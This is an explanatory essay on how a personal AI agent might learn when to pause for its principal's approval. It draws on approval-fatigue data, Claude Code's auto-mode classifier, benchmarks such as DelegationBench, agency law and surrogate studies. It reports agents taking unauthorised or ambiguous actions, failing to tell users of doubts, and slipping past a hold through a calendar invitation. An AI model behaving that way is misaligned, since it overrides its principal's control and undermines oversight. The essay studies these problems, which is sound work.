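A hold works only if the code recognises the action and the preference that applies to it. Code can easily check whether a recipient is on Maya's list of relatives. But if the hold doesn't cover calendar invitations, the agent could put the news about her father's care in one, and her sister would receive it without any check.

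## When the principal's own record is a poor guide

When software holds an action for the principal's approval, her answer becomes part of the record the agent learns from. That record is misleading if she has stopped reading what she approves. The largest set of figures on how people answer such requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

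These figures alone do not prove that people are careless, because most single actions are routine and a careful user would approve most of them too, while a plan contains more to disagree with. To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode let through.

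The testers were not working on their own projects, so a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about. People guarding their own files would probably do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start. Part of the decline may have occurred because people who click quickly get through more requests, so they made up a larger share of the testers who remained after 50.

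An agent trained on such clicks would learn not to hesitate. Suppose it pauses when the probability that its principal would stop an action is above 0.1, the threshold in the earlier examples. If it learned only the overall rate, it would put that probability at 0.03 and never pause. If it learned a separate rate for dangerous commands, it would estimate 0.17 from the early clicks and pause, but 0.05 from the late ones and go ahead, even though the danger would be the same.

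A person may also have approved a request without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

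The three main views are that an agent should copy what its principal does, copy what she would do on reflection, or apply the same risk check to everybody.

### Copying what the person does

The case for copying behaviour is that choices commit people in a way that statements do not. If Maya says she wants to check every payment but approves them all unread, her approvals may show how much checking is worth to her. An agent that discounts them assumes it understands her better than she does. Predicting behaviour also has the advantage that anyone can compare the prediction with what she does next.

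In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries and to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent predicted their choices better from their past choices than from their instructions.

But someone choosing between two lotteries compares them, whereas someone who clicks "approve" for the sixtieth time may only want the request to go away. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners examined an agent's work depended on time pressure, trust and the importance of the task. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. They also note that a refusal can be ambiguous, because it may reject one action or the agent's whole approach.

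This objection applies to learning from every click, but an agent could still learn from the more careful ones. If Maya opens a draft, changes a sentence and sends it, she has read it, so her agent could give that decision more weight than an approval she gave within half a second.

### Copying what she would do on reflection

On the second view, Maya's agent should follow the choices she would stand by after thinking about them. She would not want it to treat an approval she tapped at midnight as her policy on family messages. Yan's study of permission rules shows how far people's considered answers can differ from what they approve. Before supervising a simulated day, participants said whether they would want an assistant to take certain actions alone, ask first or never take them. In 56 cases, a participant who had said "never" to an action that went beyond the day's tasks later received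 a request to approve it. Participants approved 24 of these requests, and 17 of the 35 people who had written their own rules approved at least one. The whole study took about 11 minutes, so tiredness probably explains little of the difference.

However, these people may have had good reasons to change their minds. They gave their earlier answers before the day began and knew more about the trip the assistant was managing by the time the request arrived, so the earlier answers were not necessarily better informed.

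An agent also can't easily observe what someone would choose on reflection. If Maya approves a message and her agent holds it back because it thinks she would really want to wait, it has replaced her decision with its own guess. The risk is much smaller if the agent uses the guess only to add a pause, because a mistaken pause delays her only briefly and leaves the decision with her. If the agent wrongly refuses to send the message, or stops asking her, it takes the decision away. An estimate of what she would want on reflection is therefore a good reason to ask her once, but not to overrule her answer.

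### One risk check for everybody

Claude Code's auto mode avoids the problem of misleading records by not learning from them. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, it immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. A language model checks all other actions in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged.

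The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. Most of its instructions are the same for everyone, but users can edit which systems to trust, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. The program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

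| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent went too far, so the true rate for both stages could be from about 9% to 30%.

The argument for a common check is that it works from the first day and does not get tired. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, but the result agrees with the experiment. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individuals and teams,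 although the published figures cover only programming.

A check for danger would not stop Maya's message to her sister, because the message doesn't destroy or leak anything. She could add a rule about messages to relatives, but to rely on such rules she would have to foresee every case in which she would hesitate. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that commercial agents often make people choose between answering many permission requests and using an automatic reviewer they have little control over.

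The check's own mistakes also suggest that consent is harder to judge than danger. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Even a general check therefore has to judge what a particular user has agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

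Using the same check for everyone is best for actions that are dangerous for anyone. A principal's careful choices are the best evidence of what she wants, and her considered answers are most useful where her clicks have become automatic.

### Why hesitation need not carry over to delegation

Even a perfect record of when Maya hesitates over her own actions would not be enough to determine when her agent should pause. Some of her pauses come from limits that the agent does not have. She may put off comparing six insurance policies because it would take her a whole evening. Her agent can compare them in minutes, so it has no reason to wait before it starts, but it should pause before it signs her up for one.

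Many participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) wanted AI to do much of a task but leave the important decisions or the final approval to them. One wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". An agent that learned only that its principal is slow to make appointments could not tell whether she dislikes searching for times or wants to choose the time herself.

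The agent also has its own weaknesses, so it should sometimes pause where its principal would not. Suppose Maya asks it to cancel Sophia Silva's flight, and two passengers have that name. Maya knows which one she means. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 tasks of this kind. When a search showed one matching record and indicated that there were two, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 54% of runs on average. When it showed both, they went ahead in 20%. The newest Claude and GPT models, tested in October 2026, opened the second record every time and never went ahead.

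But when the search returned only the first record and gave no sign of another, the same new models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better here. If everything the agent is allowed to read looks the same with one match as with two, it must be equally likely to act before asking in both situations, so uncertainty can make it pause only if its tools reveal a reason for doubt.

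Changing the wrong customer's account is partly a problem for the people who build the search tools. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the first to a simulated shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search also asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched, agents completed about the same share of tasks as they had with one customer.

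The principal's statements can also mislead an agent. When users added that only one reservation matched, although the search result showed two, the earlier agents that reliably completed the ordinary task went ahead in 78% of runs, compared with 65% without the statement. A false statement about the record the agent was about to change had the opposite effect. When users asked agents to delete a folder and said it was empty, the agents were more likely to notice that it was not.

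Because agents rarely ask about unclear limits, *AM-Bench* (2026) advises users to say in advance which data an agent may use, what it may do and which changes need approval.

### Asking first or telling afterwards

The delegation regret that Pochampally and colleagues found among students came partly from losing the chance to edit. Eighteen of the 20 said they had wanted a preview of the email, and one explained that he or she might have wanted to add or remove some context. Students make such changes as they go when they write an email themselves, but when an agent writes it, they can make them only if they see a preview.

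The same students did not always ask for a veto. In another task, the agent planned a two-day schedule and saved it as a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight of them. The researchers attribute the discomfort to the agent not mentioning the file, rather than to the file itself. Telling the students afterwards would probably have been enough, because they could delete the file.

*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that about eight in ten survey respondents wanted an agent to ask first on high-stakes matters such as money, medical suggestions and family logistics, even if that made it slower. Respondents had to imagine the system, and the question did not cover how many requests they would be willing to read. People can sincerely want to be asked and still stop paying attention once the requests arrive.

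In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), Oh, Do and colleagues studied how trust changes when an agent gets this choice wrong. They showed 30 people the records of an agent working for an imaginary user over a week. The user had said either "get my confirmation first" or "go ahead without asking", and the agent's work was always correct. On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent stopped following the user's preference and rose by 1.27 when it began following it again. In one sequence, where the agent followed the preference, ignored it once and then followed it again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43.

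Needless questions reduced trust too, but people were more forgiving of them. Participants chose between an agent that did flawless work but ignored the user's preference about asking and one that respected the preference but left out a detail. They chose the agent that respected the preference 68.3% of the time when the user had required approval, but only 15% of the time when the user had told the agent to go ahead. In the second case, most people accepted an unnecessary question in return for better work.

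Participants generally judged the agent by what the user had requested, even if they would have wanted something else themselves. When two agents did equally good work, participants chose the one that followed the user's preference 85.7% of the time if they shared that preference and 90.6% of the time if they did not. Participants only read about the consequences, but their answers support learning each principal's wishes about delegation separately from her own habits. For the message to Maya's sister, q should therefore be the chance that Maya would want to stop the agent from sending it on its own.

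An agent that tells people afterwards must also do so reliably. Zhao and colleagues tested 13 earlier agents on reversible actions. Of the 12 that went ahead despite the mention of a second record, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Having a program report every such action automatically would be safer than relying on the model to mention it.

### Unclear instructions in law and in developers' rules

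Human agents also get incomplete instructions, and the law does not expect them to ask about every gap. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks for an overnight delivery without naming a service. The agent can pick one because it has "implied authority" to do what it reasonably understands the task to need. An agent that goes beyond its actual and implied authority becomes liable for what it does.

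Zhao and colleagues quote the 1958 edition of the American restatement of agency law, under which an agent who should realise that an instruction might have conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it. Maya's agent could choose the courier for a parcel to her father, but if she wrote "move Dad's money" and he had two savings accounts, it should ask which one she meant. A human agent also has a personal reason to be careful, because they may have to pay damages for a mistake. A program cannot pay damages, so its developer has to build in that caution.

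Developers' rules are similar in some respects. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published framework for how its models should behave. Its October 2025 version lists ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, including controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that agents should fill gaps in unclear instructions while controlling their effects on the world.

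Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It encourages Claude to keep working where it can, for example by making choices that are easy to reverse. It recommends special caution just before a destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the time.

Agency law and both developers allow an agent to fill small gaps without asking. The main difference is that agency law bases the decision to stop on what the particular principal would want, while the developers' general rules base it more on what the action could do. A user can add personal limits by stating them, but the rules don't include a way to predict limits she hasn't stated.

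### Combining three reasons to pause

A personal agent could use all of these reasons together. It would

pause if the action is on a fixed list, or if its own doubt is above a limit, or if q_u(x) is above a limit

The fixed list covers actions such as sending passwords to other people. The agent should not remove an action from the list just because its principal keeps clicking "approve". If the agent is in doubt, it should look for the answer first and ask only if it cannot find one.

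Separating the reasons for stopping limits the damage from careless approvals. An agent that had wrongly learned that Maya never hesitates would still stop before sending her password. But it would not stop before sending the message to her sister, because only the prediction about Maya covers that case.

The price is more needless pauses, since each test adds its own false alarms. Consider 100 actions that need no pause for any reason. Suppose the fixed list wrongly stops 0.4% of them, as auto mode does, the doubt test 5% and the prediction of hesitation 10% (the last two are invented). If the errors are independent, the share that the agent stops is

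1 − 0.996 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.148

or about 15 of the 100. If the three tests always made their mistakes on the same actions, the figure would be 10. An agent that took 350 such actions in one session would send about 52 needless requests. In Anthropic's study, people who had seen that many were stopping only about 5% of dangerous commands.

Some of these pauses are avoidable. The agent should pause over a doubt only when a wrong guess would matter, so it should not ask Tom about his two lunch branches. It could also show Maya several related actions together as a plan. People reject plans far more often than single actions, which may mean they read plans more carefully, although Anthropic did not test this.

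A second look at each flagged action, as in auto mode, also reduces needless pauses but misses more of the necessary ones. If a needless pause counts as one point and a missed pause as nine, then with auto mode's error rates the second look lowers the total only when fewer than about 8% of all the actions checked need a pause. Dangerous commands may well be that rare. But if Maya would want to be consulted on 15% of her agent's actions, a predictor of her hesitation with the same error rates would do better without the second look, with about 16 points per 100 actions for the quick stage alone and 23 for both stages.

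## Testing whether the agent's pauses match the principal's

To test an agent that predicts when Maya would want it to stop, a developer has to compare the agent's pauses with Maya's decisions about situations the agent has not seen. The agent also has to carry out tasks during the test, because models often behave differently when they do a task than when they answer questions about it.

### Collecting the principal's decisions

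The test needs situations from Maya's life, such as 200 actions her agent might take over two months. None of them should closely resemble a case the agent learned from. If the agent's record includes three messages from a thread about her father's care, the fourth message is a poor test, because the agent could succeed just by recognising the thread. Taking the test cases from months after the record ends avoids most of this overlap.

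Maya decides every case before she sees what the agent did, since otherwise she might go along with it. Medical researchers take a similar precaution when they test how well relatives predict a patient's choices. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) asked the companions of 200 emergency patients to leave the room while each patient chose between treatments for an imaginary stroke. They then asked the companion the same questions.

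For each case, Maya picks one of four answers: go ahead, show me first, get advice, or decline. The question should be about what she wants her agent to do, because people often want an agent to stop where they would not stop themselves. She should answer only a few cases a day, or approval fatigue will make her test answers unreliable too.

The agent then faces the same situations in a sandbox, a copy of Maya's mail, calendar and payment accounts from which nothing reaches the outside world. It receives each task as Maya would put it, such as "let my sister know what the doctor said", with no mention of permission. It can ask her a question at any point. The sandbox allows unwanted actions and records them, so the log shows what the agent would have done. Each case needs several runs because a language model may stop in one run and act in the next.

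The score counts every case, including those where Maya would have let the agent go ahead throughout, which the Perfect Timing Score leaves out.

### Scoring 200 decisions

Suppose Maya wanted the agent to stop in 30 of the 200 cases. The table compares four agents. The last column adds 9 for each missed pause and 1 for each needless one, as in the earlier examples.

| Agent | Correct pauses | Needless pauses | Missed pauses | Agreement with Maya | Kappa | Cost |
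|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pauses | 0 | 0 | 30 | 85% | 0 | 270 |
| Always pauses | 30 | 170 | 0 | 15% | 0 | 170 |
| Generic | 12 | 18 | 18 | 82% | 0.29 | 180 |
| Personal | 21 | 9 | 9 | 91% | 0.65 | 90 |

The agent that never pauses agrees with Maya more often than the generic agent does, although it misses all her hesitations. As with CowCorpus, an agent can score high because many cases need no pause.

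Those cases don't raise precision or recall. The generic agent scores 40% on both, because 12 of its 30 pauses were correct and it caught 12 of Maya's 30 hesitations. The personal agent scores 70% on both, with 21 out of 30. Precision equals recall for each agent only because each pauses as often as Maya wants. An agent that paused 60 times and caught 24 of her hesitations would have a recall of 80% but a precision of 40%.

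Cohen's kappa uses all 200 decisions and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the personal agent had placed its 30 pauses at random, it and Maya would both go ahead in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of cases and both pause in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so chance agreement is 74.5%. Their actual agreement is 91%, which gives a kappa of (0.91 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. The agent that never pauses has a kappa of 0 because its actual agreement with Maya, 85%, is the same as its chance agreement.

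Kappa can be very low when agreement is very high. In one of Bryant and colleagues' questions, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Patients and companions agreed 96% of the time, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly everyone wanted the drug. The researchers consider this result misleading and suggest that another measure, AC1, which was 0.96, may be more meaningful.

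For hesitation, the low kappa is more useful than AC1. Only five of the 200 patients turned the drug down, and the companions made the same choice for just one of them. AC1 gives little weight to such rare cases. In the example above, AC1 would be 0.83 for the agent that never pauses, 0.76 for the generic agent and 0.88 for the personal one, so an agent that ignored Maya entirely would score almost as well as one that had learned most of her hesitations.

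Thirty hesitations are also too few to measure the personal agent's recall precisely. If the measured recall is 0.7, its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.084, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 86%. Halving that interval would require four times as many hesitations, or about 800 decisions.

Comparing two agents on the same cases is easier, because only the hesitations that one caught and the other missed count toward the difference between them. Suppose both agents caught 10 hesitations, the personal agent alone caught another 11, and the generic agent alone caught another 2. If the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur about 2% of the time.

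The developer could also fill the test with situations likely to make Maya hesitate. This reduces the uncertainty in the recall estimate but inflates precision. The personal agent pauses needlessly in 9 of 170 ordinary cases, or 5.3%. In a test with 100 hesitations and 100 ordinary cases, it would make about 70 correct pauses and 5 needless ones, for a precision of 93% instead of 70%. The developer would have to reweight the results to match Maya's normal mix of tasks.

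The three forms of hesitation also need separate counts. An agent that shows Maya her tax form when she wanted her accountant to check it has stopped at the right point but chosen the wrong form of hesitation. But splitting 30 hesitations three ways leaves very small groups. If Maya would have refused in six cases and the agent stopped in four of them, its true rate of stopping in such cases could be from about 30% to 90%.

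### Ruling out simpler explanations

An agent could reach a kappa of 0.65 by learning what most people want, without learning anything about Maya in particular. The developer can check this by running a pooled model on the same cases. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison for survey answers in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them surveys. In the November 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, using different amounts of information.

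| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The person's interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographics to predict people's answers was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Interviews and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the rate at which people repeated their own answers, so the model had learned something about individuals.

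The same information did not help with choices that involved real money. Participants played five economic games, including one where they decided how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone, while a rule that predicted the average choice for everyone had an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Maya's test should therefore use decisions about concrete actions rather than general attitudes.

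A second check is to score Maya's agent on Tom's answers. Suppose Tom wants a pause in 30 of the 200 cases and Maya's agent also pauses in 30, but only 11 of these cases are the same. The agent still agrees with Tom 81% of the time, but its kappa is 0.25, down from 0.65 on Maya's answers. If kappa had stayed near 0.65, the agent would have learned habits that Maya and Tom share. The developer should also test Tom's agent on both sets of answers, because Tom may be harder to predict.

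Park and colleagues ran a related check with 200 participants, comparing each person's simulation with the real person and with a simulation that had no information about them. Simulations based on demographics matched the uninformed simulation 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the uninformed simulation 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time, so only these resembled the individual more than they resembled people in general.

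The developer can also write pairs of situations that differ in one decisive detail. For example, two messages to Maya's sister could match in length and tone, but one is about their father's scan and the other is about holiday photographs. The agent should stop before sending the first and send the second. Other pairs should differ only in something Maya does not care about, such as the day of the week, and the agent should treat both versions alike. An agent that stops whenever it sees the word "sister" will fail the first kind of pair even if its overall score is good.

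Finally, Maya should answer some of the cases again a few weeks later, since an agent can hardly match her better than she matches herself. Suppose she again wants a pause in 30 cases, and 24 of them are the same as before. She then agrees with herself on 94% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.76, so the agent's kappa of 0.65 is about 85% of hers.

Researchers often report a simulation's accuracy as a percentage of people's own consistency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes simulations of individuals that predicted 71.7% of answers, about 88% of people's own consistency. Such percentages can make a model look better than it is. In Park and colleagues' data, predicting the most common answer for everyone would reach 75% of people's own consistency without using any personal information.

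An agent can also match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. If Maya would want a pause in a certain situation 80% of the time, two of her answers about it agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but an agent that always pauses there is right 80% of the time. Differences between two rounds of answers also mix random variation with real changes of mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients made unpredictable changes to their wishes about treatment. If Maya changes her mind for good, the agent should learn the new preference, and the developer should score it against her newer answers.

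### DelegationBench

*DelegationBench*, released in October 2026, comes closest to this design. It concerns permission for actions that are possible and harmless in themselves, whereas MemPABench tested agents on invented users and HIL-BENCH hid facts that the agent needed. Pochampally (2026) wrote 156 short scenarios for the benchmark, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model chooses to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse.

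These options only partly match the three forms of hesitation. Asking for permission corresponds to letting the principal think, but asking for a fact addresses the agent's own doubt. No option sends the question to an adviser, and "refuse" is closer to a safety refusal than to a personal one.

Most of the scenarios (96) form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in a pair are meant to differ only in whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or who will see the result. In one pair, the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 p.m. The user asked for that change in one scenario and only for a review of the next day's calendar in the other. Another 12 scenarios leave out a necessary fact, and the remaining 48 test whether models react to risky-sounding words, rephrasing and borderline requests.

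The reference labels are the majority answers of three computer science students, who labelled every scenario independently. They were judging requests from an imaginary user, so none of them was deciding what an agent should do with their own files or messages. They all agreed on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and gave three different answers on 7. The majority answer was to act in 69 scenarios, ask for permission in 71, request a fact in 8 and refuse in only 1, so the benchmark can't show how well models recognise when to refuse.

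Pochampally tested ten models five times on each scenario. The models' agreement with the majority of students ranged from 50.6% for GPT-OSS-20B to 73.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Always asking for permission would have matched the majority 47.7% of the time. The models made different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where the students would have stopped, and held back in 19.4% of those where they would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20.2% and 29.0%.

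*DelegationBench* gives three reasons not to rely on such scores. One is that a high score doesn't mean a model responds to what matters. A simple rule that looked for risky words and signs of missing information agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule to make this point, after seeing the scenarios, so it isn't a fair competitor. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a real model, showed the same weakness. It had the highest agreement, yet raising the stakes didn't change how often it chose to act in any of the 12 pairs that tested this.

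Models can also react too strongly. In the 12 pairs that vary whether the user requested the action, the models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not requested it. The students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and in 8 of these pairs most students would still have let the agent go ahead. Some pairs are also flawed, because 13 of the 24 that vary the stakes or whether anyone can undo the action change something else too, such as whether the task can succeed.

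The format of the question also affects the result. Pochampally put 48 of the scenarios to each model in five formats, for example with the options in a different order or with no options at all. How often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act shifted by up to 52.5 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. Some models also gave different answers when the same question was repeated. In the main test, models gave the same answer all five times in 53% to 94% of scenarios, depending on the model. A developer who tested Maya's agent with one question format and one run could therefore get a very misleading score.

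The most important warning for personal agents is that every model Pochampally tested asked the user less often when it had to act than when it judged a proposed action. For this comparison, Pochampally turned the same 48 scenarios into tasks in a sandbox with 15 simulated tools. The models no longer saw a proposed action and had to work out what to do. They had up to three turns and could ask the user a question.

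| Model | Asked for permission when judging | Stopped to ask when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |
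| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% |

The experiment does not show why the results differed, because the sandbox changed several things at once. The models had to construct the action themselves and answer in another format, and the task did not mention permission. That last change may explain much of the difference, since a question about authorisation gives a model a reason to consider it. Real requests rarely contain such a reminder, so the sandbox figures are probably the better guide to what an agent would do for Maya.

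Safer ways of doing the task, such as moving a file to the Trash instead of deleting it permanently, can explain little of the drop in how often agents asked. An automatic check classed only 38 of 1,133 tool calls as narrower or safer than the action in the original scenario.

The judging test would also be a poor way to choose a cautious agent. On the 29 scenarios where Pochampally could check the details of each action, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to act in 45.5% of its judgments, the lowest rate of the ten models. In the sandbox, it used the proposed tool in 81.4% of runs, the second-highest rate. The judgments were more useful for predicting when a given model would act, because each model was more likely to act in the sandbox in scenarios where it had chosen to act in the judging test.

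When an agent asks a question, the tester has to check what it asked for. Pochampally answered 227 of the agents' questions with a fixed "yes". Agents that had asked only for permission then went ahead 97.5% of the time. Those that had asked about timing went ahead only a third of the time, since "yes" does not answer "now or tomorrow?" Counting every question as a request for Maya's approval would mix pauses that reflect her hesitation with pauses where the agent needed information.

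Models did much better with explicit rules. Pochampally gave three models written policies that specified when to act and when to ask, and they chose correctly in 97% to 100% of cases. The tasks were short and the policy was in full view, unlike in the long sessions where agents lose their instructions. Still, the results suggest that a model would find a clear rule, such as "show Maya messages about her father", easier to follow than a general expectation to know when to stop.

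A model's score depends heavily on which of the three students' labels it is compared with. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one student 77.9% of the time and with another only 52.7%. The order of the models stayed almost the same whichever student's labels Pochampally used, so shared labels may be good enough for ranking general-purpose models, though not for measuring how well a model serves a particular person. None of the models had any information about the students, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent could have learned their differences.

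### One standard for every user

*HumanAgencyBench* goes further by treating deferral as desirable for everyone. In it, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test six behaviours that they believe help people stay in control of their lives, including "Defer Important Decisions". In 500 simulated requests, a user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to leave a job, and promises to act on the answer. The user also gives a reason why the model should decide, such as stress, because models in early trials consistently left the decision to the user when the request gave no reason.

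Another language model scores each reply, starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault on a fixed list. The average score for deferring decisions was 39.2%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Models from the same company also differed widely. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. As in the sandbox tasks, a model could sound cautious without leaving the decision to the user. A typical reply expressed hesitation about making the decision and then recommended what to do anyway.

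If Maya wants help thinking through a job offer and Tom wants a straight recommendation, the benchmark rewards the same reply to both. A personal test would reward the reply each of them wanted. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores, and advise against treating the results as a ranking or a target. They use a common standard because satisfying a user can differ from supporting that user's control over their own life. For example, someone who always wants the model to decide may be giving up more control than they realise.

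The 468 people who scored 900 replies across the benchmark did not share a single standard. Agreement between one rater and the average of the others was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The scoring model agreed better with the average rater, at 0.58. Its scores may therefore be a fair estimate of what people think on average, but a personal agent has to match the judgment of the person it acts for.

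### How well relatives predict patients' choices

Human surrogates provide a useful comparison. A relative or chosen representative who decides for a patient is supposed to use substituted judgment, as someone with a power of attorney is. Researchers test how well surrogates do this by describing imaginary illnesses to people who can still decide for themselves, recording which treatments they would want, and asking their surrogates to predict the answers.

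*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when patients had chosen them or discussed their wishes with them. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median accuracy of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%.

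The questions behind these figures were unusually hard, so the figures are not a target for agents. More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned treatment to save or prolong a life, which most people have never had to decide about. Predicting whether Maya wants to see a message may be much easier. Still, the figures show that people can live with someone for years and have large gaps in what they know about that person's wishes.

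Relatives may do no better than a general rule. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, built a pooled model from opinion surveys. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. This rule was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios.

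The researchers had to interpret some vaguely worded scenarios before applying the rule, and the scenarios they could use were easier than the rest. The result still shows why an agent needs a pooled comparison. A rule that uses no information about the patient does as well as a surrogate who is right 78% of the time, so that accuracy alone doesn't show that the surrogate knows the patient well.

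Studies disagree on whether discussing treatment in advance makes surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, notes that earlier conversations may not make partners significantly more accurate, in line with the 2006 review. But the dementia review includes two studies from the 1990s that found an improvement, one of which had surrogates listen to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. Surrogates' own attitudes may also influence their predictions. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believe they should follow their partner's wishes but cannot entirely set aside their own, and some errors may come from their own willingness to take risks.

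Surrogates also don't always notice when they are guessing. When Bryant and colleagues asked about joining an experimental drug trial whose design changed as results came in, patients and companions agreed only 49% of the time, no better than chance. The companions' average certainty was still 7.5 out of 10, compared with 8.4 for the question on which patients and companions agreed 96% of the time. A personal agent needs to be better at recognising when it is guessing, because it has no reason to ask if it is confident in a wrong guess.

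Machines have predicted patients' preferences about as accurately as relatives do. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 model's accuracy reached 70.6%, which its developers describe as equal to or better than typical estimates for surrogates. Those estimates come from other patients and other questions, so they don't show which is more accurate. Earp and colleagues recommend a direct comparison in which people, surrogates and machines all answer the same scenarios.

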